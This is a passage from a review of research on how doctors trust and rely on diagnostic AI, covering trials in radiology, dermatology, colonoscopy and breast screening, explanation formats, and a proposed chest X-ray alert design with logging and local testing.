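Because the experiment did not include a physician who asked a colleague or looked something up, it can't show whether the clinicians objected to AI or to a physician who seemed to need help. Yang and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who sought advice appeared less competent, even when the advice improved their decisions. The participants in the experiment were volunteers from one health system, about 7% of a mailing list of some 4,000. They answered in August and September 2024, and the penalty may have shrunk since then as more doctors have started using such tools.

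If doctors elsewhere expect the same reaction, some may say that a human should make the diagnosis even though they privately trust the AI, and others may use it without telling anyone. Suzuki and colleagues cite the American experiment as a sign that social factors affect acceptance, but they did not test for such a penalty in their Japanese survey. They did ask respondents whether the people around them were optimistic about AI's potential in medicine. Doctors' answers averaged 3.59 out of 5 in 2025, so Japanese doctors do not seem to feel surrounded by disapproval of AI. But people can see value in AI and still look down on a doctor who relies on it, as the American clinicians did.

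### Does a human improve the result?

A doctor working with an AI improves the result only if she can tell which advice to change. To find out whether doctors add anything, researchers need to compare the AI alone with the AI and a doctor together. The sepsis experiment allows a rough comparison. Physicians who saw a single recommendation made many more optimal decisions than they would have by always following it. In the Pakistani trial, however, trained doctors working with a language model scored lower than the model alone.

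The largest trial of AI in breast screening tested it as an aid to radiologists, who still read every mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to screening with or without AI (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, 2026). Without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Europe. With AI, the software sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and marked suspicious areas for them.

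Screening with AI found 80.5% of the cancers that came to light at screening or in the following two years, compared with 73.8% without AI. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer correctly got the all-clear. An earlier analysis found that AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). The workload fell because the radiologists used the AI to select which mammograms needed only one reader.

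The benefit to patients is less certain than the increase in detection. Screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other, a difference of 76. But cancers that appeared between screenings, which are often more aggressive, numbered 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the 76 extra cancers would therefore probably not have surfaced within two years. Finding them early may have helped some of these women, but others may have had a cancer that would never have harmed them.

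The trial gives good evidence that one radiologist with AI can replace two for low-risk mammograms. It does not show whether the remaining radiologist improves on the AI, because no group was screened by AI alone. Gommers said that the results do not support replacing healthcare professionals, since at least one radiologist still read every mammogram.

The results also don't carry over easily to the patients doctors worry about most. *Augmentation or erosion?* distinguishes between tasks where an AI flags findings in images and open-ended reasoning, where a doctor has to combine scattered information into a diagnosis and a plan. A patient's job, family and wishes can matter a great deal when she has several illnesses and comes in feeling tired, but they have almost no bearing on whether a shadow on her mammogram is a tumour.

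## Do doctors rely on AI as much as they say they trust it?

Researchers usually measure trust in medical AI by asking people about it. Of the 140 studies reviewed in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, 57 measured trust, and 41 of those used self-reports. These scores are hard to compare with behaviour, because a score of 3.6 out of 5 doesn't correspond to any particular share of advice followed. Researchers can still test whether trust and reliance rise and fall together. Experiments suggest that doctors who trust an AI more usually follow its advice more, but that lowering their opinion of an AI doesn't always make them follow it less.

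### The same advice under two names

An older experiment from the United States and Canada shows how much doctors' behaviour can differ from their opinions. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and to 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at these X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each X-ray came with a short patient history, a list of findings and a suggested diagnosis.

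Some of the doctors read that this advice came from CHEST-AI, a deep-learning model, and others read that it came from Dr S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist. The instructions said that both performed as well as experts. Human experts had actually written all the advice, so only the stated source differed. Each doctor received correct advice on six films and incorrect advice on two.

The doctors rated the advice from 1 to 7 on how far they agreed with it, how useful it was, how much they trusted its source and whether they would consult that source again. Radiologists rated it about half a point lower when they thought it came from an AI. The less specialised doctors rated it about the same either way.

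The name made no significant difference to either group's diagnoses, but radiologists performed 40% better with right advice than with wrong advice, and the other doctors 38% better. On the two films with wrong advice, 28% of radiologists accepted the wrong diagnosis both times and 28% rejected it both times. Among the other doctors, 42% accepted it both times and 17% rejected it both times.

These figures measure reliance more than diagnostic skill. A doctor who rejected a wrong suggestion was scored as correct even if her own diagnosis was also wrong. No doctor read the films without advice, so the experiment can't show how many of the errors doctors would have made anyway. The participants were also young (72% were aged 25 to 34), and less experienced doctors may rely more on advice.

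Gaube and colleagues suggest that the difference in ratings may have been too small to affect decisions, that the ratings may not have reflected what doctors really thought, or that doctors gave the answers they considered proper. The first explanation is the simplest, because a doctor has to either accept or reject a diagnosis, and a slightly lower rating may not change that decision. A radiologist who accepts any advice she rates above 4 would still accept it if her rating fell from 5.5 to 5.

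A recent pilot study fits this explanation. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) showed 59 nurses and 9 physicians 21 written cases each. Every case came with an AI recommendation, which was wrong in 11 of them. Participants trusted the wrong recommendations about 0.8 points less on a seven-point scale, but still accepted half of them. They also rejected 16% of the right ones. With so few physicians, this is weak evidence about doctors, but it shows that people can sense a problem with advice and accept it anyway. The doctors in the X-ray experiment also felt less confident when they relied on wrong advice.

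Radiologists who rate AI below a human colleague in a survey therefore won't necessarily check its advice more strictly. The X-ray experiment showed no sign that they do, although it can't rule out a small effect. The experiment compared two labels for the same advice, so a doctor's own general level of trust could still matter.

### Trust and rank in a Japanese experiment

In Japan, doctors who said they trusted an AI took more of its suggestions. Harada, Katsukura and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, studied 22 doctors in one university hospital department in January 2021. Each doctor read 16 case histories that an AI had compiled from real patients' information, and had two minutes per case to list up to three likely diagnoses. Eleven, chosen at random, also saw ten diagnoses that the AI suggested for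 each case. The right diagnosis was among the ten in only half of the cases.

The researchers counted how many of the doctors' diagnoses were also on the AI's list. Doctors who never saw the list still matched it 55.1% of the time, because doctors and AI often produce the same diagnoses. Those who saw it matched it 70.2% of the time. The difference of about 15 percentage points measures the list's influence, which varied with the doctors' trust in AI and their rank.

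| Doctors | Number with the list / without it | Matches with the list | Matches without it | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the AI | 6 / 7 | 78.0% | 55.0% | 23.0 |
| Did not trust the AI | 5 / 4 | 60.8% | 55.2% | 5.6 |
| Interns | 3 / 2 | 79.3% | 52.5% | 26.8 |
| Residents | 4 / 4 | 69.9% | 54.6% | 15.3 |
| Attending physicians | 4 / 5 | 63.7% | 56.4% | 7.3 |

Attending physicians and doctors who did not trust the AI adopted its diagnoses less often than the others, and in both groups the list's effect could be due to chance. But the result for doctors who did not trust the AI comes from comparing five people with four. The significance tests also treated the 975 diagnoses as independent, although diagnoses by the same doctor tend to resemble each other, so the results look more certain than they are. Harada and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory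 because they had not specified this outcome in advance.

The table can't separate the effect of trust from that of rank either, since the attending physicians may have been the ones who distrusted the AI. Working habits may matter too. Most residents and attending physicians said they thought of their own diagnoses before checking the list, while most interns checked the list as soon as they had read the case.

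The list influenced doctors even when it did not contain the right diagnosis. In those cases, 56% of the diagnoses made by doctors who saw the list were on it, compared with 40% for doctors who did not see it. Doctors with little trust in the AI were less influenced by these lists, but they also took less from the list when it was right.

In the much larger German experiment, dermatologists who trusted the AI more also moved further towards its advice, which supports the link between trust and reliance. This is compatible with the X-ray experiment, in which Gaube and colleagues changed the name of the advice's source and found that doctors' opinions shifted but their decisions did not. The German and Japanese researchers instead compared doctors who trusted the AI with colleagues who trusted it less.

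### When a language model cites its sources

Doctors' reliance also depends on what an AI shows them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries with CORA, a system built on a language model. CORA searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook before it answers, and displays the passages it used.

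Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each one, they chose an answer alone, saw CORA's answer and its passages, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and then kept or changed their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 736 decisions, 110 changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong.

The doctors switched from a wrong answer to CORA's right one 64.3% of the time (relative AI reliance) and kept a right answer when CORA was wrong 64.6% of the time (relative self-reliance). If they had switched equally often whether CORA was right or wrong, the two figures would have added up to 100%. They add up to 128.9%, so the doctors could tell good advice from bad to some extent.

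These averages conceal a large difference between cases where doctors thought the passages supported CORA's answer and cases where they didn't.

| The doctor's view of the passages | Switched to the right answer when CORA was right | Gave up a right answer when CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None supports CORA's answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |
| At least one supports it | 93 of 121 (77%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |

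When doctors saw support in the passages, relative AI reliance, which rises when they drop a wrong answer for CORA's correct one, was 77% instead of 34%. Relative self-reliance, which falls when they drop a correct answer for CORA's wrong one, was 35% instead of 92%. Both changes come from a greater willingness to replace their own answer with CORA's, and doctors don't know when they decide whether they are correcting an error or introducing one.

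A passage can also seem to support a wrong answer if it discusses the right disease and drug but lacks the fact that would settle the question. A doctor who checks only whether the passage is on topic will mistakenly think it supports the answer.

Still, the doctors had some reason to be swayed by the passages. CORA was right 92.9% of the time on questions where most of the doctors who rated the passages saw support for its answer, compared with 65.8% on the others. The doctors would have done better by deferring to CORA more often. The table covers 219 disagreements in which either the doctor or CORA was right. The doctors ended up with 141 correct answers, whereas always following CORA would have given them 171. They missed 61 chances to correct an error and gave up 17 right answers. If they had always followed CORA, they would have avoided those 61 missed corrections but lost all 48 of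 the right answers that CORA contradicted.

The passages may not have caused the difference in reliance. Chanda and colleagues did not vary the citations, and the doctors judged them after seeing CORA's answer. A doctor who already found the answer convincing may have read the passages generously, and her conviction would then explain both her judgment of them and her decision to switch. The figures for self-reliance also rest on only 48 decisions. Part of the overall gain in accuracy may come from doctors thinking about the question twice, because no group reconsidered its answers without CORA.

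The researchers did not ask the doctors how much they trusted CORA. But they cite an earlier experiment in which non-experts reported more trust in a language model's answers when these came with citations, even randomly chosen ones. So citations may raise both stated trust and reliance even when the answer is no better.

### AI that shows its tools

Citations also impressed the three American physicians in *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026). The physicians judged o3's answers to 315 cases that included medical images. o3 is an OpenAI model that can search the literature, use clinical calculators and examine parts of an image, and it shows the user when it does so. For comparison, the physicians also saw answers from o3 without tools and from an older model, GPT-4o.

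The physicians preferred the reasoning of the version with tools in 84% of cases. The most common reason, given in 45% of those cases, was that it cited literature or guidelines. When they rejected its reasoning, they usually complained that it was circular.

The physicians also ranked the three models' final answers by how willing they would be to adopt them. Yan and colleagues counted ranking a wrong answer first as over-reliance, and ranking a right answer second or third as aversion.

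| Version of o3 | Wrong answers ranked first (over-reliance) | Right answers ranked lower (aversion) |
|---|---|---|
| With visible tool use | 23.9% | 4.6% |
| Without tools | 27.4% | 52.9% |

Visible tool use appeared to make physicians much readier to accept right answers but hardly better at rejecting wrong ones. Both measures are unreliable because of the ranking method. Physicians had to put one answer first even when all three were wrong, which must have happened often, because the version with tools was right in only 34.9% of cases. A physician who would have acted on none of the answers could still have counted as over-reliant. If two models were right, only one could come first, so the other's right answer counted as a case of aversion. This could explain much of the 52.9%.

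The study also found that physicians rarely said they would adopt an AI's answer when they disliked its reasoning. They ranked the answer from the version with tools first in 58% of cases when they preferred its reasoning, compared with 2% when they rejected it. But the same three physicians gave both opinions about the same cases, and none of them made a decision about a patient, so the results don't show whether trust leads doctors to rely on AI in practice.

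### What happens when the AI is off

Doctors may come to rely on AI in ways that appear only when it is off. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI for finding polyps in late 2021. After that, the AI switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in about the three months before its introduction with those done without it in about the three months after. It excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each clinic after the introduction, when doctors were still getting used to the AI.

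The study measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies done without AI, the rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. The rate fell at all four clinics, and adjusting for the patients' age and sex hardly changed the result.

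A possible explanation comes from an eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues, in which doctors' eyes moved less during a colonoscopy when an AI was also looking for polyps. If doctors get used to waiting for the AI to mark a polyp, they may search less thoroughly on days when no marks appear.

On days with AI, the detection rate was 25.3%, also below the 28.4% from before its introduction, though this difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues point out that randomised trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI if their doctors have become worse at working without it. But some other change at the clinics, such as in the patients or the workload, could also explain a fall on both kinds of day.

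Both did change. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, argued that tiredness or hurry alone might have caused doctors to find fewer adenomas. He also doubted that doctors with an average of over 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might have changed their habits instead.

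The study was observational and did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI. Doctors also showed no sign of missing more of the most dangerous growths. They found an average of 0.062 advanced adenomas per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after, but these growths are too rare for a firm conclusion.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed a more favourable interpretation, "skill reallocation", in a letter to the journal titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. When a tool reliably does part of a task, doctors practise that part less and can pay more attention to others, such as inspecting the whole lining of the bowel. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this harmful only if doctors can no longer cope when the AI is absent or misleading. The Polish data don't include the time doctors spent inspecting the bowel,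 so they can't confirm that doctors redirected their attention this way.

Other correspondents worried that AI could make doctors worse at finding serrated lesions, a type of growth that the study's detection rate did not include. Budzyń and colleagues agreed that the effect might be larger for these lesions, because they take more effort to recognise. They also stressed that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, which only rigorous trials could test.

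A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies that 13 doctors performed in three phases: before using AI, while using it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

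| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the less experienced doctors' improvement while using AI was statistically significant. Neither group differed significantly between the first phase and the last.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies' results differ because they measured unaided performance at different times. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Doctors who use AI on some days may search less carefully on the others, but return to their old habits once it is gone for good. However, the Norwegian trial did not count polyps under 5 mm, so it could have missed a decline in the detection of small adenomas. Some of the less experienced doctors also performed very few colonoscopies in the last phase.

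Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline, although the doctors may have improved for other reasons in that time. *Augmentation or erosion?* searched for direct evidence that AI erodes doctors' skills and found only the Polish study. That study is a reason to keep checking how doctors perform without AI, but it does not prove that AI makes them worse.

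Nobody reported asking the Polish doctors how much they trusted the AI. If they started to search less carefully, they may not have noticed, and a questionnaire can't measure reliance that doctors are unaware of.

### How far stated trust predicts reliance

Doctors who report more trust tend to follow a particular AI more than their colleagues do. The evidence comes mainly from the German dermatologists, and the small Japanese experiment suggests the same. But stated trust is a poor predictor of how much advice doctors will follow overall. Relative AI reliance was only 10% among the German dermatologists, who were rating images, but 64% among the physicians who used CORA, which answered written questions and displayed its sources. Asking doctors about their trust in "AI in medicine" would not have predicted so large a difference.

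Stated trust is an even poorer guide to whether doctors follow the right advice. The more trusting dermatologists also accepted more bad advice. Low trust does not reliably protect patients either, since the radiologists who gave an AI lower ratings followed its mistakes about as often as a colleague's. Trust scores from Europe, Japan and Korea may therefore help predict who will use AI most, but they can't show where patients are safest.

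## How should diagnostic AI be designed in light of this evidence?

Developers can raise doctors' trust in an AI fairly easily. Adding citations, for example, seems to make doctors more willing to accept its answers, whether right or wrong. Patients would gain more from calibrated trust, which rises and falls with the AI's accuracy, so a good design would help doctors tell good advice from bad. Researchers have tested only some of the proposed measures on doctors. The measure doctors ask for most is an explanation of the AI's answer, but explanations have had mixed results.

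### Why more trust is the wrong aim

Among the German dermatologists, higher trust in the AI went with more acceptance of its right advice but also of its wrong advice. Küper and colleagues measured trust on a five-point scale. With each extra point, relative AI reliance (switching from a wrong answer to the AI's right one) was about 5 percentage points higher, and relative self-reliance (keeping a right answer against wrong advice) was about 7 points lower.

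In the experiment, when the doctor and the AI disagreed and exactly one of them was right, it was the AI about 71% of the time. Over 100 such disagreements, a doctor with one more point of trust would correct three to four more errors and give up about two more right answers, a small net gain. If the AI were right in only half of the disagreements, she would lose more right answers than she gained, and she would break even if it were right in about 58%. These estimates compare more trusting doctors with less trusting ones, and persuading a doctor to trust an AI more might have a different effect.

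Extra trust can therefore improve the average result while harming the patients for whom the AI is wrong. A doctor who could identify those patients would not face this trade-off.

Calibration can also mean trusting an AI more. The dermatologists rejected most of the advice that would have corrected their mistakes. Küper and colleagues recommend helping less experienced, trusting users to spot the AI's errors and encouraging experienced doctors to reconsider their first opinion.

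### Which explanations do doctors want?

*Implementation of AI in radiology* (Gotta, Grünewald et al., 2025) surveyed 169 German internists, surgeons and GPs who refer patients to radiologists. When asked what would most influence their trust in AI that reads scans, 56.3% chose transparency, 25.0% clear rules on liability and 11.7% data protection. The sample is better than most in this field because the doctors were chosen at random from hospital and practice websites, and 37% of the 453 invited gave usable answers. However, most of the hospital doctors in it were junior.

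"Transparency" in this survey covered both how the AI works and which data its developers trained it on. A developer can publish the training data once, but has to explain the AI's reasoning again for every patient. The survey doesn't show which the doctors wanted more.

The Italian survey asked respondents which types of explanation they preferred: text, an image showing the areas that most influenced the AI's output, or a set of similar cases. Almost all chose more than one. *Augmenting, Not Replacing* reports that imaging specialists preferred images and other doctors preferred text. It counted neurologists and oncologists as imaging specialists, so the group of other doctors was probably small.

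### Do explanations protect doctors from wrong advice?

In an American trial published by Jabbour and colleagues in 2023, 457 hospital clinicians, including nurse practitioners and physician assistants, judged what was causing patients' breathing failure. Without AI, their accuracy was 73.0%. Advice from a deliberately biased AI lowered it by 11.3 percentage points. When the advice came with an image highlighting what the AI had focused on, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points.

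The highlighting should have revealed the bias. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the highlighting marked irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The small improvement with highlighting could be due to chance, but with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2 points, the trial can't rule out that highlighting prevented more than half of the harm.

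*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment with 35 neurosurgeons in which highlighting also added little. Their accuracy in reading brain scans was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's answer, and 88.5% with both the answer and highlighting. The improvement from highlighting was not statistically significant.

Written explanations may be riskier. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), Kayser, Menzat and colleagues showed chest X-rays to 85 doctors and medical students who were not specialist radiologists. The participants thought they were using four different AIs, but all the advice came from one model, which was right 70% of the time. The advice came with no explanation, a heat map (which colours the areas that most influenced the AI), a written explanation, or both a heat map and a written explanation.

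Participants liked the written explanations best and the heat maps least. They judged the AI with heat maps to be 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the two were equally accurate. But when the advice was wrong, participants with text alone did worse than those with heat maps (by 6.2 percentage points) or with both (by 7.3 points). Across all cases, participants' accuracy did not differ significantly between the four versions.

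Three radiologists had rated how factually correct each explanation was. When the advice was wrong, a poor explanation helped participants notice the error, while an accurate explanation misled them. For example, a text may accurately describe a shadow on the lung and still support the wrong diagnosis. Text and heat map together improved accuracy by 6.3 points over no explanation, but only when right advice had a good explanation or wrong advice had a poor one, which a developer can't count on. Text misled Kayser's non-specialists, although it was the format that Italian doctors outside imaging wanted.

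A newer experiment offers more encouraging evidence for written reasoning. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. One group worked without AI, and three saw advice from GPT-4, a language model now several generations old, as either a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points higher than those who saw only a diagnosis.

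Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the AI's errors, but their figures give this limited support. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it produced reasoning and 75% when it gave only a diagnosis, so some of the gain came from more accurate advice. The advantage of showing reasoning remained after a statistical adjustment for this, but not in an analysis limited to cases where GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three.

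When the AI's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw its reasoning followed the diagnosis 30% of the time, about as often as those who saw no reasoning (25% to 31%). With the ranked list, radiologists gave the AI's wrong first choice 63% to 80% of the time. These shares come from only four to seven wrong diagnoses per format, and the cases differed between formats. Still, a longer list doesn't seem to have made the radiologists more sceptical. The form of advice also mattered in the American sepsis experiment, where a single recommendation led to better decisions than a list of options to avoid.

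Bjelogrlic and colleagues cite a possible reason for these mixed results, from work by Vasconcelos and colleagues. An explanation reduces over-reliance if it makes the advice easier to check than to accept blindly. By that reasoning, a box around a suspected collapsed lung is useful because the doctor can look there at once, while a fluent paragraph is less useful because checking it takes longer than believing it.

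### Warning doctors where the AI is weak

If explanations don't reliably expose wrong answers, diagnostic AI could at least show doctors when an answer is likely to be wrong. It could display its confidence in each finding, and its developer could publish its accuracy for each type of patient and image. These measures would address doctors' worries about opacity and about training data that left out patients like theirs.

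An AI's confidence figures must be accurate, so that about 80% of the findings it marks as 80% certain are right. In the German dermatology experiment, the researchers varied the confidence shown on the AI's slider at random, so it could not have helped anyone decide when to follow the AI.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found 11 studies in which clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence. It links this match to confidence signals, feedback on performance, better explanations and other features, so it is weak evidence for any one of them. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* recommends that developers state an AI's intended use, limits and uncertainty. This is sensible advice, but the paper does not test it.

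Interviews from outside Europe, Japan and Korea suggest how doctors might use such information. For *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026) interviewed 11 Thai radiologists who had used AI for chest X-rays every day for about four years. Some had learned which findings the AI often got wrong, and checked those again. A list of these common errors could give new users the same knowledge from the start. Another radiologist trusted the AI more when it displayed its confidence. That added trust helps patients only if the displayed confidence is low when the AI is wrong.

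Doctors can't always rely on their own feeling of doubt. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection*, a study of tooth decay, AI made dentists and dental students more confident in their wrong answers as well as their right ones. Among students and general dentists, confidence became a poorer guide to whether an answer was right.

### Letting the doctor decide first

Designers could also withhold the AI's answer until the doctor has recorded her own. She would then examine the whole image without the AI directing her attention, and she could easily see any disagreement afterwards. This addresses fears of losing human input and skill. In *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, some experienced clinicians said they already consulted AI only after making a decision, to protect their judgment.

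*The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography* calls this the second-reader approach and notes that many approved products use it. In the concurrent approach, the doctor sees the AI's marks while reading. In the first-reader approach, the AI searches the images and the doctor reviews what it found.

AI marks can be hard to ignore, especially for inexperienced readers. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans, some with false AI marks. Inexperienced readers called 63% of these scans unremarkable without the marks and 23% with them. Very experienced readers called 63% unremarkable with and without the marks.

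Doctors who make a diagnosis before consulting AI can still abandon a correct answer afterwards. In *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department*, residents diagnosed children's fractures alone and then with AI. The AI led them to correct a wrong diagnosis in 4.1% of patients and to abandon a correct one in 1.5%. Their accuracy improved overall, but more than a quarter of the changes were for the worse.

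*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), an American randomised trial, is the best direct comparison of showing physicians the AI's opinion before and after they answer. It found no advantage in answering first. The 70 physicians in the trial were given written cases and a version of GPT-4. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

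These results don't show that seeing the AI first is safer. The AI alone scored 87%, while physicians using conventional resources scored 75%, so anything that drew physicians towards the AI's answers would tend to raise their scores. The researchers did not insert errors into the AI's answers, and protection against errors is the main reason to let doctors decide first. In their design, physicians also pasted their own answers into the AI along with the case, and the researchers noticed that its supposedly independent opinion seemed to drift towards theirs. An AI that gives a second opinion should receive the case without the doctor's answer.

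German breast screening has used a version of this approach. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covered about 462,000 women at 12 sites. For 260,739 of them, at least one radiologist used the AI. If a radiologist judged a mammogram normal but the AI found it highly suspicious, an alert marked the area, and the radiologist had to accept or reject the alert. Radiologists also saw in advance which mammograms the AI had labelled clearly normal, so not all of their initial readings were independent of the AI.

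Radiologists saw alerts on 2,233 examinations and accepted 1,077 of them, or 48%. The accepted alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses, about one for every 11 alerts shown. A second radiologist might have caught some of these cancers anyway. After adjustment, screening with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and led to slightly fewer women being called back for more tests. The radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the comparison wasn't randomised, and some of the researchers worked for the company that makes the AI. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the alerts from that of the "normal" labels.

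### What experts recommend but have not tested on doctors

Before adopting an AI, a hospital can test it on past images from its own patients and compare the output with confirmed diagnoses. This addresses the concern that an AI trained elsewhere will fail on local patients or scanners. The hospital needs enough cases of each type. If the AI finds 90 of 100 collapsed lungs, its true detection rate is probably between 83% and 94%. If it finds 18 of 20 on bedside films, the range is 70% to 97%, which is too wide to be reassuring.

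Local tests can also help a hospital choose the AI's threshold, the level of suspicion at which it raises an alert. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* suggests pairing doctors who seldom call an image abnormal with a more sensitive AI, and using a higher threshold where false alarms matter more. The study did not test matching thresholds in this way.

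To address the concern about accountability, diagnostic systems should log the doctor's initial judgment, the AI's advice, the software version and the doctor's final decision. A hospital needs this information to trace an error, though it doesn't settle who is liable. Doctors may still object to having the AI's role recorded in a patient's file. At Geneva University Hospitals, a workshop panel rejected a proposal to record AI involvement in the prescription or care plan.

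A diagnostic AI may perform worse after a software update or when a hospital buys a new scanner, so hospitals need to keep checking it. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* recommends studying the doctor and the AI together, including how long decisions take, instead of testing the AI against doctors. It makes sense to monitor them together too, because doctors can grow less careful even if the AI's accuracy stays the same.

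Doctors can also help to design the tool. *Augmenting, Not Replacing* calls for this in answer to the Italian complaint that developers don't understand clinical practice. In November 2026, Bjelogrlic and colleagues proposed a method for this, which they had tried in Geneva with a panel of health professionals, patients, students, software developers and other staff. It consists of six workshops of about an hour each:

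1. Participants say what they like and dislike about AI, with no prepared list to guide them.
2. They sort possible forms of transparency into essential, useful and accessory.
3. They rate how much transparency they would need before accepting AI in five situations, from a public chatbot to advice on treatment.
4. They repeat the ratings after a technical briefing.
5. Lawyers answer the questions that have come up.
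6. Participants vote on concrete features.

In the second workshop, 84% of participants rated the ability to request human review of an automated decision as essential, the highest share for any item. Stating the AI's confidence, documenting its training data and explaining the main factors in a decision were each rated essential by 68%. By the end, the panel had accepted 79 of 151 proposed features without changes.

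Before building anything, a developer can use a panel's votes to find features that staff will refuse to use. But the votes record only the panel's preferences. Participants in *Fool Me Once?* preferred the explanations that misled them, so a developer who follows the votes still needs to test the result.

### An example: a chest X-ray reader

If a hospital's emergency doctors read chest X-rays at night without a radiologist, and they trust AI but have had no training in it, the main danger is that they will accept its mistakes. The design therefore shouldn't depend on their being sceptical.

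The doctor opens the X-ray without any AI marks and records what she sees. If the AI's findings match hers, nothing appears, because seeing the agreement would make her more certain even when both were wrong. If the AI rates a finding she left out as highly likely, an alert puts a box around the area and shows beside it how often such alerts were right in the hospital's own tests. She accepts the alert, rejects it or asks the on-call radiologist. The AI stays off for bedside X-rays because it failed its local test on them, and the screen shows that it is off.

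The AI never reports that something a doctor found is absent. This means it won't correct her false alarms, but it also can't cause her to abandon a correct diagnosis because she trusts the AI.

| Part of the design | What the hospital does | Evidence from doctors |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI shows | A box around the area, the local success rate of such alerts, and a notice when the AI is off | Mixed for highlighting, little for the rest |
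| When it shows it | After the doctor's own reading, and only if she may have missed something | Large but non-randomised use in German breast screening; no advantage in the American trial of written cases |
| What it logs | First reading, alert, response, final reading and software version | Recommended only |
| What users learn | The AI's known weak points, and practice on local films with right and wrong alerts | No test of this combination |

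Suppose the doctors read 1,000 X-rays, of which 50 show a collapsed lung. They find 40 and miss 10. The AI raises an alert on 8 of the 10 they missed, but also on 24 X-rays with no collapsed lung. The doctors accept 7 of the 8 correct alerts and reject 18 of the 24 false ones. They now find 47 collapsed lungs and have 6 new false alarms, which a radiologist can correct.

The log lets the hospital measure reliance as well as accuracy. On these alerts, relative AI reliance is 7 ÷ 8, or 88%, and relative self-reliance is 18 ÷ 24, or 75%. If doctors started accepting nearly every alert, relative self-reliance would fall, and the hospital could raise the threshold or repeat the training. The hospital needs the right answers to calculate these figures, so the next day a radiologist reviews every film that had an alert. She also rereads a random sample of the other films, because no alert appeared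 for the two collapsed lungs that both the doctor and the AI missed.

In the training, doctors practise on alerts that are sometimes wrong and learn at once which ones were. The hospital shouldn't expect too much from the session, because doctors in Pakistan still followed bad advice after a 20-hour course.

The design could also make doctors look less carefully, as may have happened in the Polish colonoscopy clinics. This would appear in the log as a rise in first-reading misses, for example from 10 to 15 in 1,000 films, but only after some patients had depended on the AI to catch what their doctors missed.

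### Do the safeguards cost too much time?

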